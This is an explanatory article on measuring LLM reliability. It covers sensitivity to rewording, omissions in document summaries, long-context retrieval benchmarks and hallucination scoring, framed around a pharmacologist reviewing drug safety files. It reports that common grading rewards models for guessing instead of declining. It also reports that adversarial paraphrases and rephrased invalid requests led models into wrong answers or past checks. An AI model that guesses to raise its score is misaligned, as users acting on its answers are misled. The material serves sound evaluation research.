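### What the best and worst cases mean

Faghih and colleagues interpret the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording as its "latent" knowledge, which it has but does not always retrieve. They interpret the share it answers correctly in every wording as its reliable knowledge. GPT-4.1 would then have latent knowledge for about half of the SimpleQA questions and reliable knowledge for a quarter.

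The lower figure is easier to defend, as long as the rewordings are sound. The upper figure probably includes lucky guesses. Faghih and colleagues argue that luck is unlikely because a free-text answer could be almost anything, as in their example of guessing the capital of France from thousands of cities. But a model that does not know a fact can often narrow the choice. If the right answer is among ten plausible candidates and each new wording in effect picks one at random, at least one of nine wordings will produce the right answer 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹).

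Both figures also depend on how many wordings the tester uses. Each added wording can only lower accuracy on all wordings and raise accuracy on at least one. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each wording would get all of them right 81% of the time with two wordings and 39% with nine. Real results are not independent, but gaps from studies with three and nine wordings still cannot be compared directly.

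The pharmacologist asks one fixed question, so only accuracy on that wording matters. When hospital staff type their own questions, average accuracy across wordings gives the expected share of right answers. Accuracy on every wording matters when two people must not get conflicting answers about the same patient.

### Model size and written reasoning

Larger models are generally more robust to paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3 on GSM8K. From the smallest model to the largest, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% to 4.1%, while accuracy rose from 62.7% to 94.2%. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 50 open models by a different method and also found that sensitivity declined with size. It also declined when models were trained further on example answers and when prompts included solved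 examples.

SimpleQA does not fit the pattern. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest mismatch rate there, 9.1%, because it declined to answer 90% of the questions and got none right. Lunardi and colleagues also found that the most stable of their smaller models tended to be the least accurate. Among larger models, stability and accuracy rose together.

Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers usually helps. It reduced the mismatch rate of the largest Qwen 3 model from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA and from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems. But on SimpleQA the rate rose for four of the six model sizes, including the largest, where it went from 15.0% to 20.5%. A model cannot work out an obscure date it never learned the way it can work out a sum, so reasoning may just lead it to different guesses. For the smallest model, reasoning also cut the share of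 unanswered questions from 90% to 38%, which left far more answers that could change. The comparison is inexact because the judges disagreed on more of the reasoning models' answers, and those questions were dropped.

Lunardi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered stability by about 7%. This does not necessarily conflict with the Qwen 3 result, because they prompted ordinary models to reason and took a vote over five attempts, whereas Qwen 3 has a built-in reasoning mode.

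### Tests of newer models

All 13 models in the main study date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates should not be used as estimates for the strongest models of late 2026. Somewhat newer models still show the effect in tests, though the best of them show it less often.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, tested GPT-5 on paraphrases written by a small model they had trained to cause wrong answers. The small model was rewarded when a judge accepted the meaning as unchanged and a second model then answered wrongly. On SimpleQuestions, another set of factual questions, about 10% of GPT-5's correct answers became wrong after one such paraphrase, and 26% after at least one of five. The figures for Qwen2.5-3B were 40% and 87%. On TruthfulQA, the figures for GPT-5 were 6% and 15%.

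These rates are closer to the worst case than to what ordinary users would encounter. They also depend heavily on the judge. Rewarding the paraphrase writer for causing wrong answers favors subtle changes of meaning that the judge misses, and each one would count as a failure of GPT-5.

Rewording affected average performance in some more specialised tests but not others. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording caused no detectable change in their accuracy, but 8% to 23% of their answers changed. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on turning operators' plain-language requests into measurable performance targets. Rephrasing made the models accept invalid requests that they had previously rejected. The rejection rate fell in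 15 of 16 set-ups, by up to 18.8 points, though including solved examples in the prompt reduced the drop. These errors are worse than random ones because a carelessly phrased invalid request can get past a check that the operator may be counting on.

### Asking the model to rephrase

If a model answers correctly under some wordings of a question but not others, it might do better by considering several. Faghih and colleagues tested this approach, which they call self-paraphrasing, on part of SimpleQA. They prompted models to write several versions of the question, use them to understand what the user wants, and then give a single answer. They count it as an improvement for six of seven models because the share of correct answers rose.

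| Model | Correct, before → after | Incorrect, before → after | Not attempted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |

The main effect on GPT-3.5 was that it stopped declining to answer, even though the prompt told it to say when it did not know. It gave about nine more wrong answers for every additional right one, and its success rate on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. Somebody who acts on its answers without checking them would be worse off. GPT-4.1 was the only model in the table that clearly benefited, with correct answers up 2.4 points and wrong answers up 0.2 points. GPT-4o became more cautious and gave fewer correct and fewer wrong answers.

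### Training for stability

Developers can also train a model to handle rewording. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) built a set of multiple-choice questions for this training from items that Llama-3.1-8B answered reliably in some wordings but not in others. In training, the model restates the question, paraphrases it, and checks that its answer stays the same.

To measure stability, Choi takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of each question, averages it over all questions, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm. A one-point increase therefore means the average spread has halved. After training, Llama's stability score on general knowledge rose from 2.19 to 2.63, meaning the spread shrank by about 26%, and its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.8%.

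The maths results were mixed. Llama became more stable, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 40.5%, but it became slightly less stable. Only Qwen3-4B improved on both. Training that rewards agreement can evidently produce more agreement on wrong answers, so a developer who reports only a higher stability score may be describing a model that has become less accurate.

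Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their troublesome paraphrases. On SimpleQuestions, the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, so it still failed on at least one wording for 83% of them. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 26.4%, but the share answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. This suggests that training mostly made the model more consistent on facts it could already produce and added few new ones. The gains also appeared on a second dataset and with paraphrases from other models, so the model had not just adapted to one style of rewording.

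### When variation does no harm

Some questions have several right answers. A model asked which country borders Greece may name Albania under one wording and Bulgaria under another. Elazar and colleagues therefore left such facts out of their stability measure. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that where a task allows several legitimate outputs, scoring against a single reference adds noise that no improvement in the model can remove. Faghih and colleagues accept that variation can be welcome in summaries and creative writing, and restrict their tests to facts and maths.

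The objection is much weaker for questions with one right answer, because two conflicting answers cannot both be correct. It still applies to some mismatches, however. If a model gives a wrong date under one wording and declines to answer under another, the pair counts as a mismatch, but declining is better for the user than repeating the wrong date.

Borderline cases are harder to classify. If a trial reports a mild rise in liver enzymes, experts may disagree about whether that is liver injury, and a model's answer may depend on whether the question says "injury" or "damage". The pharmacologist can learn from this change that her question needs a definition, which she would not have learned from a model that answered "no" every time. The change does not show that the model misread the paper.

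Faghih and colleagues argue, however, that a model sensitive to wording may serve some groups worse than others, because people word their questions differently according to their dialect, background and command of the language. An average over rewordings written by GPT-4.1-mini would not reveal this, because those rewordings are all fluent.

A paraphrase test also rewards a model for ignoring differences in wording, some of which change a question's meaning. A model that gave the same answer to both "Did any patient develop liver injury?" and "Did the drug injure any participant's liver?" would look stable while missing the distinction between an event and its cause. Detecting that fault requires pairs of questions that are worded similarly but have different answers.

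## Recall from supplied documents

A model that gives stable answers may still miss the footnote on page 14 every time. Testers therefore have to measure document recall separately.

Suppose the pharmacologist gives the model the complete safety file for her drug, with trial reports, physicians' letters and laboratory tables, and asks for everything relevant to liver injury. The model has to find every relevant passage, including those that mention jaundice without using the word "liver". It has to ignore the rest, which may include liver findings for a different drug. It has to combine what it found, since a table may list patient 31 as jaundiced while an appendix shows that patient took the placebo. It also has to follow the file even if it learned in training that the drug is safe for the liver.

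When a model fails to ignore irrelevant text or to combine relevant passages, its answer usually includes something false, such as another drug's side effect, whereas failing to locate a passage just makes the answer shorter.

### Seventeen findings out of twenty

Say the file contains 20 relevant findings, and the model's summary reports 17 of them along with one that is false.

Recall = 17 / 20 = 85%

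Precision = 17 / 18 ≈ 94%

The pharmacologist sees 18 statements, 17 of them true. Looking up all 18 in the file will expose the false one, and checking six at random gives her a one-in-three chance of catching it. These checks can't reveal the three missing findings, because the summary doesn't mention them. As with the papers marked "no", she could find them only by reading the file herself. The wording gives her no warning either, since the model could have written the same summary of a file that held only those 17 findings.

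Readers do sometimes notice omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with planted errors in which physicians reviewing clinical notes caught omissions about as often as false statements. A physician may know what such a note should contain, while the pharmacologist has no such expectation about a file she has not read.

### Omissions in real summaries

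In *OmitEHR* (2026), language models wrote summaries of 25 hospital stays, a program ranked possible omissions in each, and two clinicians independently reviewed the top ten. Both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. The average was 2.84 omissions per summary, but the true figure could be higher because nobody reviewed candidates below the top ten.

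The average rises to 5.64 if only one clinician has to consider an omission meaningful. At least one clinician considered 141 omissions meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. Any figure for document recall therefore depends on who lists the relevant findings. Some omissions are also deliberate, because a summary has to leave things out.

Omissions are also the most common error in products that draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation, making up 54% to 86.3% of all errors in three published audits cited by Fox and colleagues. Fox's team also compared 98 clinician-written notes from public datasets with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the dataset with a published breakdown, most discrepancies were missing facts.

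Fox and colleagues found that model judges, which hospitals and vendors could use to check notes for omissions, were bad at detecting them. Each test paired a sound note with a copy containing one error, and they measured how often the judge scored the flawed copy lower, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. They attribute this to the judge having no text to check when asked whether anything is missing.

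Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of sound notes. Another caught 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions. *OmitEHR* reports similarly weak detection, with a conventional model judge finding only 0.68 omissions per summary that both clinicians confirmed.

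### Finding a passage

The simplest test of document recall is the "needle in a haystack". A tester inserts one sentence into a long text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Passing is weak evidence of good recall, though failing shows a serious fault. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that a single sentence can hold only a little evidence, and that it stands out because it is unrelated to the surrounding text.

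OpenAI's MRCR test makes retrieval harder by placing several similar pieces of writing in a long artificial conversation and asking the model to reproduce a particular one. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs", which requires the model to keep track of order and tell near-duplicates apart. The hardest common version has eight such pieces, but each question asks for only one, so a perfect score does not show that the model would find all eight if asked for a complete list.

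The word "tapirs" also appears in both the question and the poem, which makes the search easier. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap in wording. In one example, a sentence in the text says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model can recognise the sentence as relevant only if it connects the opera house with the city. The pharmacologist's file poses the same problem wherever a physician wrote "jaundice" or "yellow eyes".

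### Advertised and usable length

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Developers advertise its size in tokens, and several now offer a million. Users can tell from the size whether a file will fit, and the tests above measure how accurate models remain as the text grows.

Modarressi and colleagues defined a model's effective length as the longest text on which it keeps at least 85% of its short-text score. GPT-4o was advertised as handling 128,000 tokens, but its effective length was 8,000. That model is now old, and the best current models do far better on retrieval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports nearly perfect scores on the MRCR retrieval test up to a million tokens. Small open models have improved much less, according to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026).

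| Model | Test | Shorter text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR, eight similar items | 100% (256K–512K tokens) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR, eight similar items | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary question answering | 86.4% (4K) | 77.0% (32K) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7% (4K) | 17.2% (32K) |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6% (4K) | 4.0% (32K) |

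Two models with the same advertised context window can differ greatly in recall. *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on the eight-item MRCR test at a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra later scored 20 points higher. A model's usable context length also depends on the task. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B kept 89% of its short-text score on ordinary questions but only 47% on NoLiMa.

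*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) showed that longer input can lower a model's accuracy even when the model finds everything it needs. The models tested used facts less well when those facts came with a lot of other text, so better retrieval alone would not have been enough.

### Irrelevant text

Bolton and colleagues found that adding two unrelated abstracts badly hurt the performance of the smaller models they tested. The effect can be much weaker in newer models. *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* describes a test by Wisedocs, a company that processes medical records for insurers. Wisedocs mixed irrelevant forms, including insurance claims and vehicle inspection reports, into its test cases. The forms had a small effect on most of the 11 models and the largest effect on smaller models with reasoning turned off.

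*UNREAL* (2026) compared passages chosen at random with passages that search software had picked for their similarity to the question. The relevant passage was always present. The similar passages lowered NoLiMa scores more, and the gap widened as the amount of text grew. For the pharmacologist, a liver report on a related drug is therefore a greater hazard than invoices or a vehicle inspection report, which are easier to rule out.

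One remedy is to give the model less to read. Many products do this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which search software selects passages and gives the model only those. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested a common form of this search on 609 news articles, with questions that each needed two to four facts. The ten best-matching passages included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%.

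In those cases the omission happens before the model reads anything, so the model could not repair it even if it read perfectly. The user may not know that the software selected what the model would read. Banerjee and colleagues did not try more elaborate search methods, which might find more. Still, someone who uploads 100 papers should find out whether the model reads all of them or only excerpts.

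### Combining facts, and following the document

Models that easily find single facts can fail when they have to use many together. In *NeedleChain* (2025), GPT-4o and four open models were nearly perfect on ordinary planted-fact tests. Their accuracy began to fall once a question depended on more than ten facts, and it was no longer high at 50. This happened even when the entire text was about 500 tokens, roughly a page, so length was not the cause.

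A model can answer correctly by guessing or remembering, without reading the evidence. Banerjee and colleagues therefore required models to cite the lines they relied on. In one test, a line in a long text mentions that Stuart is vegan, and the question asks who cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. A harder version adds a second relevant fact elsewhere in the text, and the model should cite both.

| Model | Cited the main fact | Cited the second fact |
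|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |

Some missing citations may be harmless, because the second fact agreed with common knowledge and a model could answer correctly without reading it. But a user who checks only the cited lines would then see half the evidence. Asking for citations also helped some models answer. The Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 percentage points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters.

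In another version, the second fact contradicted common knowledge, and the prompt told the models to answer only from the text. GLM-5.2's correct answers fell from 79% to 72% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 28% to 8%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered a high share correctly, but they cited the right evidence less often. This version tests such conflict better than Bolton and colleagues' reversed abstracts, which may not have contradicted anything the models had learned.

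The facts were artificial, but reviewers care about this kind of conflict. If most of the literature describes a drug as safe for the liver, the trial that found otherwise is the most important document in the file. It is also the one that conflicts most with the model's training, so the model may discount it.

### Whether the middle still gets lost

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information near the beginning and end of a long prompt much better than information in the middle. This finding became the standard warning about long documents. It led users to expect models to overlook page 50 of a 100-page document but not page 1.

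The warning applied less well to harder questions even in early 2025. Modarressi and colleagues found that the total length of the text mattered more than the position of the passage when the question and the passage shared no words.

In retrieval tests, a fact's position in the text makes little difference to the strongest models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect MRCR score between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, so it missed nothing in the middle of those texts. In the two-fact tests by Banerjee and colleagues, the main fact was always exactly halfway through the text, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 almost always cited it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often failed to cite it, but position does not explain its results, because it did even worse on the second fact, which was at the very beginning or end of the text in half of the tests.

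Weaker and older models may still show the effect. OpenAI's o3-mini cited the fact placed halfway through 54.9% of the time and the other fact 88.4%, although the two facts also differed in kind. Researchers were still working on the problem in small open models in November 2026. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* presents a method that changes how a model encodes word positions depending on the question. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%.

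All of this evidence comes from tests with planted facts. The effect could persist in work that requires judgement about a whole record, and Wisedocs plans to add tests of position to its medical benchmark. The pharmacologist can easily test for it by giving the model the same papers in a different order and comparing the two summaries.

### Synthesis across documents

The tests closest to real use have questions that require information from more than one passage. AA-LCR, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions on sets of company reports, legal texts, government consultations and similar documents, with about 100,000 tokens of text per question. Some questions require comparing financial figures across several companies' reports. *AA-LCR v1.1*, the current version, lists Kimi K3 first with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro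 with 86.3%.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 69.3%. Some of the rise since then comes from changes to the test rather than better models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 corrected 16 answer keys and changed the grading, so its scores are not comparable with those from the original version. With 16 of the 100 answer keys wrong, a model that answered every question correctly could have scored as low as 84% on the original.

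A grader can compare an AA-LCR answer with a short key, which works for questions with a definite result but does not measure how much relevant material a longer answer left out. MLCR-AA, which Wisedocs designed and Artificial Analysis runs, comes closer to measuring such omissions. Its cases are realistic but invented medical records of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, covering many visits and providers. An expert-level question might be why a patient has not been able to return to work, when no document in the record states the reason.

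The leaderboard uses 60 of the hardest questions, each run three times, with a panel of three model judges. An answer is complete if it covers every part of the question, agrees with the reference conclusion, and mentions any gap in the record that matters to that conclusion. It is accurate if nothing in it contradicts the record. To pass, it has to be both. These were the top scores in late November 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*:

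| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | GPT-6.2 Sol, 98.9% | GPT-6.1 Terra, 98.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 96.7% |
| Complete | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 64.8% | Claude Opus 5.5, 63.3% | Claude Fable 5.1, 61.1% |
| Both | Claude Fable 5.2, 43.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 41.7% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 41.7% |

The best models almost never contradict the record, but even the most complete one gives incomplete answers more than a third of the time. No model ranks in the top three for both accuracy and completeness. The two can conflict, because a brief answer is less likely to contain an error but more likely to omit something. The contrast was sharper in August, under different scoring rules and judges. Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* reports that GPT-5.6 Terra's answers were then accurate 93.7% of the time and complete 33.9% of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 86.1% for completeness and 88.6% for accuracy,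 but only 59.4% of its answers passed overall.

Each percentage is the share of answers that passed. An answer that covers three of four parts fails completely, so a completeness score of 64.8% does not mean that the model missed 35% of the relevant facts. An answer can also fail because it draws the wrong conclusion from passages the model found. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the next two models by about four answers out of 180, which is too few to establish a ranking.

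The judges are another source of error. While calibrating an earlier panel, Wisedocs raised agreement on accuracy between its Claude and GPT judges from 12.9% to 62.3%, but they still disagreed on more than a third of the sample. Judging completeness should be easier here than in the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues studied, because the judges can check against a reference answer, which the pharmacologist does not have for a new file.

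GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at finding one item among eight lookalikes in up to a million tokens, but 41.7% on medical records of up to 64,000 tokens. A large context window and a high retrieval score are therefore weak evidence that the model's summary of a user's file will be complete. Users would learn more by counting what the model leaves out when it summarizes a few of their own files.

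## Hallucination and declining to answer

The pharmacologist cannot see what a summary leaves out, but she can check an invented statement because it is on the page. The right check depends on where the answer was meant to come from. If she asks for the drug's usual dose without supplying a document, a false answer is a hallucination. If she supplies a paper and asks for the dose in that trial, any answer the paper does not support is a hallucination.

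Whether a statement is true is a separate question from whether the source supports it. Suppose a user gives a model a paper about a drug trial and asks what dose the trial used. If the paper omits the dose and the model answers 40 mg because doctors usually prescribe that, the answer may be right, but the user cannot cite the paper for it. If the paper misprints the dose as 400 mg, a model that reports 400 mg is faithful to its source but wrong about the trial. Researchers need an answer key to test for truth, but only the source text to test for support. Most benchmarks test for one or the other, and a low hallucination rate on one kind of test is weak evidence about the other kind. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) adds that tests with a supplied text partly measure whether a model obeys the instruction to use nothing else.

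### Errors that come from training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two causes of false answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Learning from text makes some errors unavoidable at first, and the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

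The mathematical part concerns the base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. It links writing valid statements to a task that sounds easier, distinguishing valid statements from errors.

Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors. The base model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

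error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − V/E − δ

Here δ is the gap between the share of training text that the model accepts and the share of its own output that it accepts. The proof is short:

1. Let a be the share of possible errors that the model accepts. Each has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least a share a of what the model writes.
2. Let b be the share of the training text that the model rejects. If δ is zero, the same share b of its own output is text that it rejects. Valid statements can fill at most V/E of that share, because there are at most V of them with a probability of at most 1/E each. Errors fill the rest.
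3. The error rate is therefore at least a + b − V/E, less any gap δ. Since the test is half valid statements and half errors, the share of items misjudged is (a + b)/2, and doubling it gives a + b.

Training keeps δ small, because if the gap were large, rescaling the probabilities could improve the model's predictions. V/E is also tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the others. It will then misjudge about half the test items, so by the inequality, its error rate is close to 100%.

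To estimate how many questions are like this, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, 20 of which are the only one of their species on her list. She should expect about one in five further sightings to be of a species new to her. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. With δ at zero, that 20% share gives a minimum error rate of about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

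Other errors have different causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, probably because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and got the right answer, 1. Models also repeat mistakes that people made in the training text.

Hallucination can still be avoided in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer questions using only a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. But such a program would be poor at predicting text, which is what base models learn to do.

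### Why guessing pays

Further training could teach a model to decline when it does not know, but the usual grading favors guessing. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and a model that declines has no chance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining.

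OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article, shows the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, but only 24% of the answers it gives are right, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

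A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero, the score for declining, only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives k = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 90% needs 9. If a wrong dose would harm the pharmacologist's review nine times as much as a right one would help it, she wants the model to give a dose only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

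Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions. They want mainstream benchmarks to do this too, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when many other tests reward guessing. A model that could judge its chance of being right could then do well at every threshold by answering exactly when that chance was high enough.

### Objections to the argument

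The inequality applies to base models, but people mostly use models that developers have trained further. It therefore explains where errors start but cannot predict a finished chatbot's error rate, as Kalai and colleagues accept.

The underlying idea of truth has also drawn criticism. *Innovation* (2026) examines Kalai and Vempala's 2024 version, which defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version largely avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors from the start, and it adds questions and "I don't know" answers. It still assumes that the training text has no errors, but dropping that assumption should only raise a model's error rate.

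The estimate from one-off facts applies only to facts that follow no pattern, and many facts do follow one. A model that has never seen the dose used in a trial can do much better than chance by giving the drug's usual dose. It will be wrong less often than with birthdays, but its wrong answers will be harder to spot.

The claim about grading has the weakest evidence. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under the usual scoring, but they do not test experimentally whether changing the scoring changes a model's behaviour. Most benchmarks still gave no credit for declining when OpenAI built gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined about half of the SimpleQA questions, so grading cannot be the only influence on developers.

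Some prominent rankings have since changed. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, which gives no credit for declining, from version 4.0 of its main index and added AA-Omniscience, which penalises errors. Artificial Analysis has also added an option to decline to multiple-choice questions reused from Humanity's Last Exam, another of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for declining. Hallucination rates for the best models have fallen over the same period, but the models also changed in many other ways.

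No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which differs between users. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into three categories is crude. "In autumn" is a useful answer to the birthday question, though it is neither a date nor a refusal, and a date one day off may do less harm than one six months off.

### Accuracy and hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience

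*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built by Artificial Analysis. An automated system wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software, and filtered out those that were too easy for leading models. The models answer from memory, without search. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

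A model judge puts each answer into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

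Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and deducts 1 point for an error, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. The prompt does not state this threshold, although Kalai and colleagues wanted benchmarks to do so.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers only among the questions a model did not get right. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It was therefore wrong on 22% of all questions. The 32% it did not get right includes these wrong answers, so its hallucination rate was 22/32, or about 69%.

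Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and under 5% wrongly. If A is the fraction it answered correctly, then it answered 0.11 × (1 − A) wrongly, and the net score is the difference, so A − 0.11 × (1 − A) = 0.54.

The next table adds three models from the launch in November 2025, with the missing figures worked out in the same way and rounded:

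| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |

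At launch, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score. A year later, the best net score was about 50 points higher. The real improvement is probably larger, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, far below Fable 5.1's rate a year later. Yet both were wrong on about 22% of all questions, and Fable 5.1 got four times as many right on a harder set. Learning more answers can even raise a model's hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 20/30,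 or 67%, although it makes no new errors.

Which of the two 2026 models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of k points per wrong answer, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22k and Gemini 4 Carbon about 58.6 − 4.6k. The scores are equal when k is about 0.54, so Gemini is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. With the 9-point penalty that suits the pharmacologist's doses, Gemini scores about 17 and Fable −130, far below the 0 a model would score by declining every question.

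A model that declines every question scores 0, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have placed it fourth out of 36 at launch. A low hallucination rate is even easier to achieve. On an earlier version of the board, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. Its net score was no higher than the third-place score of 46, so its accuracy cannot have been much above 48%.

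Newer models have raised accuracy further. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second. The pharmacologist could not learn from a high accuracy ranking whether a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

Publishing 600 of the questions does not seem to have raised models' scores much. Across 86 models, net scores on the published and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. Scores do vary by subject. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), listed Grok 4 as the best model for health and Claude 4.1 Opus as the best for law, so the pharmacologist should look at the health results as well as the total.

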